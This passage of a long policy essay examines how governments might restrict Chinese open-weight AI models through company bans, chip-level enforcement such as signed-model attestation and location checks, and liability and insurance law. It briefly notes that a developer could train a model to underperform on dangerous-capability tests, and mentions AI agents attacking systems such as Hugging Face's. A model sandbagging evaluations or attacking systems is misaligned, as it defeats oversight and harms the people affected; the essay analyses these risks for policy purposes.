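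DoorDash estimated that replacing one of these models, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately, IANS reports. These estimates suggest that a ban would be easy to comply with for many uses and difficult for a few. Those few may need a longer transition than Kaspersky's customers got, which was about 100 days between the announcement and the last update.

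The three companies can't represent American business as a whole, because investigators chose them for their use of Chinese models. OpenRouter's figure, more than 30% of American companies' tokens, covers many more firms but comes from a single marketplace that attracts people who shop around on price. Neither figure includes models that companies run privately without telling anyone. The committees concluded that much of the use is hard to track, and one of their 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", which would require sellers to state which models a product contains (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Without such a list, a ban on hosts would miss products like Composer 2 unless somebody recognised the model inside.

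### Would a ban on companies work?

Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about AI at work, has argued that a ban binding companies would work even if people kept downloading the models. Much of the evidence supports this. A company the size of Airbnb has lawyers, auditors and thousands of employees who might report it, so it could not secretly run a forbidden model for 80,000 exchanges a day. Apple and Google removed TikTok on time although its users wanted to keep it. Open-weight models near the frontier also need expensive chips, so most of their users, unlike film pirates, depend on a host to run them.

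Critics reply that the weights would stay available. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports the view that this would make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is true of a ban on possession but less true of a ban on commercial hosting. A stronger objection is that hosting would move abroad. At least 16 companies based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. Amazon is one of them, but those beyond American jurisdiction could keep serving American customers. Feng reports that Alibaba and a platform using Huawei's chips had already adapted their hardware to run K3, so foreign hosts would not necessarily need American chips.

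A government could then order internet providers to block the foreign hosts, as British courts did with piracy sites. The British results suggest that this would deter many casual users if it covered enough hosts at once. But blocking would be a much bigger step than regulating a few cloud companies, and it would hardly affect a programmer who already uses a VPN for work.

Use that moves abroad is also harder to monitor. An American host keeps records that investigators can demand, and it can close the account of a customer who attacks other people's computers. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, notes that in late September and early October an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. A ban on American hosts would not have stopped someone who ran that model on rented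 chips in another country, and it would have given the police one fewer place to look for evidence.

A requirement based on tests could keep more use of Chinese models visible to regulators than a ban based on nationality. According to Just Security, probably no current Chinese model would come close to passing a reasonable standard, so the two rules might exclude the same models at first. But a host can retrain an open-weight model and add its own filters and monitoring, and the regulator could then test the whole service. A company that wanted a cheap Chinese model could use one legally, and the host would have a commercial reason to make it safe.

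## Building the requirement into hardware

A company that hosts models abroad can ignore an American or European rule, but it still needs chips. According to Bresnick, American companies design nearly all the AI chips now used in data centres. Some researchers therefore want to build the rule into the chip, so that it applies wherever the chip ends up. Makers of game consoles and phones have controlled software this way for more than twenty years, with better results than most of the governments in the earlier cases.

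### Consoles and phones

A console runs only programs that its maker has signed. To sign a program, the maker computes its hash and uses a secret number, the private key, to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can make one. When the owner switches the console on, it goes through a series of checks that engineers call a chain of trust:

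1. The factory has fixed the maker's public key in the chip, along with a short start-up program that nobody can rewrite.
2. The start-up program checks the signature on a second, larger program and stops if the signature is wrong.
3. The second program checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks each game or app before running it.

If one of these steps accepts a program it should have rejected, the attacker controls everything that loads afterwards.

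| Device | First sold | How long the lock held | How it failed | Could the maker repair devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | 2001 | A few months | A researcher read a key off the wires between two chips | No |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Nearly four years | A flaw in handling USB devices, then a mistake in Sony's signatures | Partly |
| iPhone | 2007 | Weeks | Flaws in the phone's software | Yes, until someone found the next flaw |
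| Xbox One | 2013 | More than ten years | A flaw in an app gave partial control in 2024 | Yes |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | About a year | A flaw in the start-up program | No |

Sony's mistake was mathematical. Each of its signatures depended on the private key *d*, the program's hash *z* and a number *k* that had to be secret and different every time. The signature consisted of a number *r*, calculated from *k* alone, and a number *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*, with all arithmetic done modulo a large fixed number. Sony used the same *k* for every program. Anyone with two signed programs could therefore subtract one signature from the other, which removes *d*:

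*k* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)/(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>), and then *d* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>*k* − *z*<sub>1</sub>)/*r*

A group of hackers explained this at a conference in December 2010, and within days people could sign their own programs as if they were Sony. A regulator that signed approved AI models would run the same risk, because anyone who got hold of its private key could approve any model for every chip in the scheme.

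The Switch failed at the first step of the chain. Its Nvidia processor had a flaw in the start-up program. Nobody could rewrite that program once the chip was made, so Nintendo could fix only the consoles it had not yet built, and more than 14 million were already in use. A similar flaw, announced in 2019, affected the iPhones Apple introduced from 2011 to 2017.

The Xbox One lasted longest partly because Microsoft's engineers treated the owner as a possible attacker and kept the important keys inside the main processor, where they could not be read off the wires as had happened with the first Xbox. From 2016, Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the lock. Sony, by contrast, removed the option to run Linux on the PlayStation 3 in April 2010, and the console's security collapsed within the year. The timing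 may be partly coincidence, but it fits the earlier pattern, in which people without a lawful way to do what they wanted wrote the tools that everyone else used.

Console locks remained commercially useful even after they were broken, because most owners never modified their consoles and those who did risked losing online play. In November 2009 Microsoft cut off modified Xbox 360s from its online service, as many as a million of them by press estimates. The owner of a modified AI chip might have less to lose, because the chip can run a model without any online service. Console makers also wanted their locks to work because they earned money on every approved game, whereas a chip maker earns money by selling chips to anyone who will pay.

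### Locked routers

In the United States, a rule about the radios in home routers nearly ended up restricting all of the routers' software. Some home routers share frequencies with the weather radars near airports. In 2014 the FCC required makers of routers that use the 5 GHz band to stop outsiders from changing the software in ways that took the radio outside its approved limits. In its guidance of March 2015, the agency went further and asked manufacturers how they prevented owners from installing third-party firmware, the basic software of a device. It named DD-WRT, a popular open-source replacement for manufacturers' firmware.

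Owners install such firmware to fix security flaws the manufacturer has ignored or to add features, and very few want to interfere with radar. After protests from engineers, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, the FCC dropped the reference to DD-WRT in November 2015 and said it wanted to protect only the radio settings. But locking the whole router was cheaper than locking the radio separately, and TP-Link, a large manufacturer, did so in early 2016.

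That August, TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle a case over routers that let users exceed the permitted power by choosing another country's settings. It also agreed to let customers install third-party firmware again and to work with chip makers and open-source developers on keeping the radio within its limits. The FCC could ask for this because radio power is a single quantity that a small separate component can limit, but nobody knows of a separate component that would make a model aligned.

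### How an AI chip could enforce a rule

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips attract regulators. Large collections of chips are easy to detect because they use so much power. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, officials can measure computing power, and only a few companies can design and make the most advanced chips. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these advantages because people can share them freely. Sastry and colleagues list several ways to enforce rules through hardware, including remote control of chips and a requirement that several parties approve a large training run, but disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

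One proposal is to limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. That would make it hard to train a large model, which takes thousands of chips working closely together, but would do little to stop people from running one. Eight of Nvidia's B300 chips together have 2,304 GB of memory, more than enough for a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Enforcing a rule in hardware about which models people may run would require chips that can distinguish one model from another.

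Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose such a chip, or "flexHEG" for short. They would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor that sees all the data and instructions going in and out. This guarantee processor could report on what the AI chip was doing or, if its owner or a government had set rules, block forbidden work. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its private key and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. A rule requiring aligned models could combine their mechanisms as follows:

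1. A regulator tests a model and signs the hash of its weights, together with the hashes of any filters that have to run with it.
2. When a data centre loads the model, the guarantee processor computes the hashes and checks the signature. At 10 GB per second, this would take two and a half minutes for a 1,500 GB model, a short delay for a model that then runs for weeks.
3. An inspector or customer can ask the chip for an attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. The chip signs its answer with its own private key and includes a random number from the questioner, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
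4. The chip stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest a compulsory firmware update every three months, for example, and the regulator could use it to withdraw approval from a model.

The fourth step would fix the main weakness of the console locks, which was that Nintendo couldn't make owners install updates. A chip that needs a fresh licence must accept updates or stop working. A chip stolen at a random point in a three-month licence cycle would work for another 45 days on average. Updates can't change the start-up program, though, so a flaw there like the Switch's would still be permanent.

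Parts of this system are on sale, but nobody has built the whole of it.

| Part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware | In ordinary use |
| Encryption of weights while a chip works on them | On sale, under the name of confidential computing |
| Attestation of a chip's identity and firmware | On sale |
| Check of a chip's rough location | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips |
| Proof of which model ran, or how someone trained it | Research, with some early private-sector efforts |
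| Guarantee processor that enforces rules on all work | Design |
| Enclosure that would resist a government's engineers | Design |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the physical security to take several years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider easier routes, such as changing the firmware of existing chips, fitting an enclosure to finished hardware or using a server's network card as the guarantee processor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working in parallel on simpler measures, including offline licences.

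The developer of a closed model may want one part of this system anyway. Petrie and colleagues describe encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them, and only with the safeguards switched on. Mistral could then have let customers run Miqu on their own servers without giving them a usable file to leak. The developer would gain from cooperating, as console makers did. This wouldn't restrict open-weight models, because anyone can load an unencrypted file on an ordinary chip. Restricting those would require chips that refuse to run anything unsigned, and owners may have paid a great deal for chips without that limit.

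### What a chip can recognise

A signature shows that a file is exactly the one the regulator approved. The chip can check this without evaluating what the model does, just as a console can check a game without evaluating its quality. People still have to decide whether the model is aligned, and their tests have the weaknesses described earlier. But the chip can stop a developer from testing one model and selling another.

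Any change to a file changes its hash, so anyone who compressed a model or fine-tuned it on their own documents would need a new signature. Unless approval took minutes rather than weeks, most businesses would ask for an exemption.

It would also be hard for a guarantee processor to distinguish unsigned models from other software, because AI chips run models mostly by multiplying large tables of numbers, as they do for weather forecasts and drug research. The processor could refuse all unsigned work, but then a meteorologist would need the AI regulator's approval to change a line of code. If it allowed unsigned work that didn't look like a language model, people would disguise their models as something else.

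Nvidia has tried to make a chip recognise and slow down one type of computation. In February 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying up its gaming cards, so it designed the new RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Ethereum was then the second-largest cryptocurrency. The company said that the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that controls the card) checked one another cryptographically. The next month, Nvidia accidentally released a driver without the limit. It strengthened the system on later cards, but in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash, which stood to profit from faster mining, released software that restored full speed on nearly all of them. Ethereum mining is one fixed, published calculation, so it should have been much easier to recognise than an unapproved AI model.

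Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could also run safety tests itself and prove the score without revealing the model. But a developer could train the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and they call making the tests reliable in that case a very difficult open problem. They also point out that misuse often depends on what happens after the computation. If a model looks for flaws in a bank's software, the chip can't determine whether the user will repair or exploit them.

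### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and people have worked hard to get round the rule. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other people linked to the company with plotting to send China restricted technology worth about $2.5 billion. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

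If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, the network that Gomes describes moved about 4,000 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000. At 19 chips per copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 62,000 chips could run nearly 3,300 copies at once. The Department of Justice and the Commerce Department said in November that they had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since President Trump took office, over chips worth billions of dollars (Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026)), a total that excludes any schemes investigators did not find.

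The same statement describes an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company. Commerce officials opened the case in 2024 after suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected its premises with the Singaporean police. The statement announced no charges, so the case was still open more than two years after it began. By then, chips that companies had bought during the investigation were running models far better than any available at its start.

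Bresnick explains that Megaspeed also drew attention to Chinese companies that use American chips located in other countries over the internet, without smuggling them. On the day of the joint statement, the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Until then, a customer in Shanghai could use a chip in Malaysia without violating any condition of the chip's export licence.

A rule built into the chip would be harder to evade by smuggling. A smuggler who moves an ordinary chip across a border has defeated the export control, but a flexHEG would still check signatures in Shanghai and stop when its licence ran out, so smugglers would have to break the device itself. The Super Micro case suggests that some of them could afford to try, since $50 million spent by a laboratory on opening enclosures would be only 2% of the value of that scheme.

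### Checking where a chip is

Congress is close to requiring a simpler check on hardware. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of detecting whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have ended up somewhere they aren't allowed. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, the act was not yet law.

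One way to locate a chip is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 km away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only by extracting the chip's private key and giving it to a machine near the server. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to tell countries apart but not neighbouring data centres, and the method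 doesn't show who is using the chip.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

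On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which reports a chip's identity and location. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reports that the company gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to customers who refused. The tool's attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia had an obvious reason to look cooperative, because the announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to answer senators' questions about smuggling. Customers are using the tool, however.

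The law may demand less than this. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of any electronic check and give it a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move equipment beforehand. Prosecutors accuse the Super Micro defendants of going further and showing an American inspector fake equipment, according to Choudhury (2026), in *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*. An attestation signed inside the chip would have been much harder to fake.

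### Old chips, home computers and foreign makers

A hardware rule can't control chips that companies bought before it took effect, unless the chips' firmware can do part of the enforcement. If the world's computing capacity doubled every year, these older chips would make up a quarter of it after two years and an eighth after three. For ordinary business use, the problem would therefore shrink fairly quickly. But a group wanting to run one forbidden model would need only a few dozen old chips, which it could buy second-hand.

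Petrie and colleagues accept that their devices would govern only the most demanding AI work, because determined people will always find some computing power outside the scheme. Gaming cards and home computers already run smaller models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, since better algorithms let developers do more with less hardware. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong and cheap model despite the export controls. The paper concedes, however, that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. Its argument is stronger against a rule that covers a fixed level of ability than against one that covers the newest models, which still need a lot of hardware. Chatham House recommends controls at several layers, including limits on training and checks on who uses models through the cloud,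 because evading all of them at once would be harder.

Physical attacks have become cheaper too. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and reads the data passing through. They used it to extract the keys that Intel's processors use for attestation, and showed that an attacker could then pass off unprotected work on an Nvidia chip as protected. The first Xbox had the same weakness, but this equipment costs at least a hundred times as much. The flexHEG design puts the memory inside the sealed enclosure, which should defeat this particular attack, but the chips now on sale don't have such an enclosure.

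The design determines how many chips one successful attack compromises. If every chip has its own key, an attacker who opens one enclosure learns only that chip's key, and a regulator can cancel it after noticing it in use in two places. Attacking each further chip would take the same work. According to the darknet paper, this type of lock could survive a first break. But a flaw in the guarantee processor's start-up program, or the theft of the regulator's signing key, would compromise all the chips at once.

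The scheme also needs every important chip maker to take part. Bresnick says Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips, though China can't yet make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for export. A strict American rule would therefore reach most of the world's data centres for some years, but it would also give foreign buyers a reason to switch suppliers as soon as they could. Chow (2026) reports that Beijing has already objected to the three chip bills, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

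Petrie and colleagues hope that the major powers will eventually agree on one open design, with changes to the rules requiring several states' signatures. They estimate that the agreement would hold if a state that broke it had at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, the race carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth at most about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation using these limits gives a similar answer. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, times as much as keeping it. The result depends heavily on how governments judge these odds, and a government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would see a clear gain from leaving.

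### Who controls the computer

The writer Cory Doctorow made the best-known case against such controls in a December 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Computation*. Doctorow argued that engineers know how to build a computer that can run any program, but not one that can run every program except those somebody wants to forbid. The nearest they can get, he said, is a computer with software that monitors its owner and blocks some of the owner's instructions. The computer has to hide this software from the owner or prevent its removal, and other people can then misuse the same mechanism. Doctorow expected the film and music industries' demands to be only the first, because almost every industry would soon have some program it wanted to stop.

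Several cases support the concern that outsiders can exploit a control built into a device, or that the control will restrict more than intended. In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold CDs that secretly installed copy protection on customers' computers and hid its files from them, and virus writers soon used the same software to hide their own. The FCC's router rule was meant to protect airport radars but led to locks on all of a router's software. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", since hackers could use them as well (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). China's internet regulator had recently summoned the company over supposed backdoors in its H20 chip. A chip that stops working unless its licence is renewed every three months has something very close to a kill switch. Whoever issues the licences could stop a foreign hospital's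 computers during a trade dispute, and an attacker who blocked the renewals could do the same.

Sastry and colleagues warn that controls on computing power could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. They recommend exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, reviewing the controls periodically and adding legal safeguards. Petrie and colleagues reply that a chip that can only report, without blocking anything, gives governments no power to coerce that they lack today.

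Limiting the rule to data-centre chips answers much of Doctorow's objection. Someone writing a novel on a laptop would own the same machine as before, and cloud companies already watch how customers use their hardware, though usually not what they run on it. The worry that the rule would expand is the hardest part to answer. A new ability reaches consumer hardware about a year after it first appears, so each year officials would see models they had restricted in data centres running on exempt gaming cards, and some officials would ask to lower the limit. A legislature could write the exemption for personal computers into the statute so that a regulator could not remove it alone. The legislature would then have to accept that anyone with a good gaming card could run an unapproved model that had been near the frontier a year earlier.

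## Using liability, insurance and purchasing rules

Chip rules can't stop a small company from running an unapproved model on a gaming card, but if the model harms somebody, the victim can still sue the company. Liability works on people and firms with something to lose, so it doesn't depend on controlling copies of the model. The legislature also doesn't have to define an aligned model in advance, because a court starts from the harm and decides who should pay for it. However, a lawsuit begins only after the damage and can take years, by which time the model is out of date.

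### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. American lawyers often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under the modern form of that formula, a firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

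Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, an expected cost of $10 million. Extra testing would cost $4 million and halve the chance, so it is worth doing because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. A firm rich enough to pay the full damages would do the testing under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, testing reduces the firm's expected damages by $5 million. Under negligence, it reduces them by the full $10 million, because a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing.

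A firm with $20 million in assets can't lose more than that, whatever a court awards. If *p* is the chance of the harm, *L* its size and *A* the firm's assets, the firm's expected loss is

*p* × min(*L*, *A*) = 0.001 × $20 million = $20,000.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Such a firm would not spend $4 million to prevent harm if doing so saved it only $20,000. Many of the small businesses that alter open-weight models are judgment-proof.

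The two rules also differ in who bears the harm that remains after reasonable care. In the example, this remaining harm is expected to be another $5 million. Under negligence the victims bear it, so the firm would release a model from which it expected a profit of $3 million. Under strict liability the firm would not release that model, because it would expect to pay more for the harm than it earned. Judges applying strict liability also don't have to decide what counts as careful testing in a field that changes every few months.

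The argument against strict liability is that developers must pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit, and very little of it if the model is free. A wealthy company would have good reason to stop publishing weights, while one with no assets to lose could continue. Strict liability without insurance could therefore shift open releases towards the firms least able to pay for an accident.

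### What compulsory insurance changes

A government can close part of this gap by making firms buy insurance before they release or deploy a model. The insurer has the assets that the firm lacks, and charges for the risk in advance. If the 0.1% were an annual chance, full cover of $10 billion would cost the small firm in the example at least $10 million a year. Extra testing would reduce the premium by $5 million and so pay for itself. A firm that couldn't afford the premium would have to stay out of the business.

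Insurance encourages testing only if the firm buys enough cover. With $1 billion of cover, testing would cut the premium by about $500,000, and the firm would skip it. The saving reaches $4 million only at $8 billion of cover. The insurer also has to be able to see whether the firm did the tests. If it charges every firm the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful.

Few insurers would sell that much cover for AI today. They have little data on past losses for setting premiums, and a flaw in one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

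The nuclear industry has had the same problem since the 1950s. American law requires the operator of a large reactor to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability at that amount. This gives every operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Frontier AI developers could form a similar pool, but there are about five of them, so each share would be large.

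Small firms are harder to cover. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have insurance, yet about one driver in seven has none, even though cars carry number plates and police stop drivers. Someone who modifies a model and publishes the weights anonymously is harder to identify than a driver. Insurance therefore works best when somebody else asks for proof of it, such as a cloud host before it rents out chips or a large customer before it signs a contract.

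### Who should pay

Several parties may have contributed to a harm, and suing the wrong one does little to prevent the next harm. Economists look for the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that this may be the firm that gives customers access to a model, because it sees new accounts, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator does. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, has a template bill on product liability that places liability first on the developer, because only the developer knows the training data and test results and controls the design.

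Both arguments are right about some harms. A host can notice a customer attacking banks, and a developer can find out before release that its model encourages delusions. But users may run a downloaded model on their own computers, with no outside host to hold liable. That leaves the developer, whoever altered the model and whoever deployed it.

| Party | What it could do | Position in late 2026 |
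|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test and restrict the model before release | Liable without fault for defects under new EU rules if it supplies the model commercially, and facing many suits in the US |
| Modifier | Repeat the tests on the altered model | Liable under the EU rules for a substantial change if it then supplies the model commercially |
| Host | Watch for abuse and close accounts | Possibly liable in the EU when it sells a model as its own service, largely untested in the US |
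| Deployer | Choose a suitable model and supervise it | Liable in the EU for a product it sells with the model inside, and under ordinary negligence law in the US |

### The European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which had long been disputed. This applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it over a network. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable even if it was not at fault, but the victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning roughly that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts will therefore have to decide, case by case, how safely people are entitled to expect a language model to behave, which is much the same as deciding what "aligned" means.

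Most claimants would be unable to prove a defect in a model with a trillion weights. The EU's product liability directive lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It also lets them order companies to disclose evidence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that companies may have to present this evidence in an understandable form. The survey also describes a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. Developers of frontier models will presumably use this defence often, except in countries such as Finland that exclude it.

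The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and putting software on an open repository does not by itself make it commercial. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. A university's free model would normally be exempt. But the directive does cover products that a business gives away in the course of trade. Kimi K3 might not be exempt, because its licence requires larger companies that sell access to the model to reach an agreement with Moonshot. No court has yet applied the exemption to model weights.

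Victims may also struggle to recover damages when someone has removed a model's safeguards. The rules extend to "any person who substantially modifies a product outside of the manufacturer's control", according to Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition*. Gomes therefore places product liability for removed safeguards on those who deploy the modified models. If the modifier is anonymous or can't pay, the victim will look for someone else to sue, and could argue that the original model was defective because anyone could remove its safeguards in a few minutes. This argument is plausible but untested.

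The directive also leaves out much of the harm that worries AI regulators. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data. Purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. Companies cannot claim at all, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive against OpenAI after the July break-in.

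The rules apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text said. Reed Smith found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing them into national law, twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial update can bring them under the new ones. Providers change hosted models so often that the new rules should cover most of these models fairly soon.

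In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore still fall mostly under the national laws of the 27 member states, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains.

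The attacks by AI agents in 2026 reopened the question. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute describes members of the European Parliament who think neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a laboratory's experiment goes wrong. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, has replied that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. The Act lets the Commission fine a provider, but the fine does not pay for repairs to the victim's servers.

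### American suits and bills

American states have begun suing OpenAI under existing laws. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Tech Policy Press reported that month, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or violence. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

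California's suit of 16 November is closer to alignment. According to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state says the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, which is the language of negligence. If the state wins, developers will have a financial reason to contain models they have not released.

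These cases will not clarify the law for some time. In May 2025, the judge in the Florida case over a teenager's suicide also let claims of defective design go ahead, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. The Institute for Law & AI told Congress that courts can rule only on the cases before them and may be slow to adapt, and that uncertain law could penalise the wrong parties.

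Several bills would give victims a firmer basis for suing. The SAFE AI Act draft's clause on liability for models' unintended actions goes beyond the civil penalties mentioned in the November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). This matters because victims receive damages, while penalties go to the government. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties need the help most because they have no contract with the developer and had no chance to choose a safer model.

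Contracts can also undo a liability rule, since developers often use them to shift the cost of accidents to business customers, who may be too small to pay. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), on strict liability, would void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. It would also ban forced arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury.

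An American judgment against a foreign developer, such as Moonshot in Beijing, would be hard to collect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, which senators from both parties introduced in September 2025, would make foreign providers register in the United States. Registration would make it easier to sue them, but a company with no American assets could still ignore the judgment. Victims would usually have the best chance of collecting from an American deployer, and the bill covers deployers in a separate section from developers.

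Other legislators want less liability. A 2025 Senate bill, the RISE Act, offered developers a liability shield in exchange for openness about training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In the earlier example, a merely careless developer would already be protected, so spending $4 million on tests would save it nothing. Supporters can answer that a predictable rule encourages investment and gets safety plans published. But the Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

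### What copyright owners learned

For forty years, copyright owners have sued over technology that other people misuse. They have sued the makers of copying tools, the companies that carry the copies, and the users.

Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, which let viewers copy films from television. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that a maker is not liable merely for selling a device that some customers misuse, if the device is capable of substantial lawful uses. A general-purpose AI model would easily pass that test.

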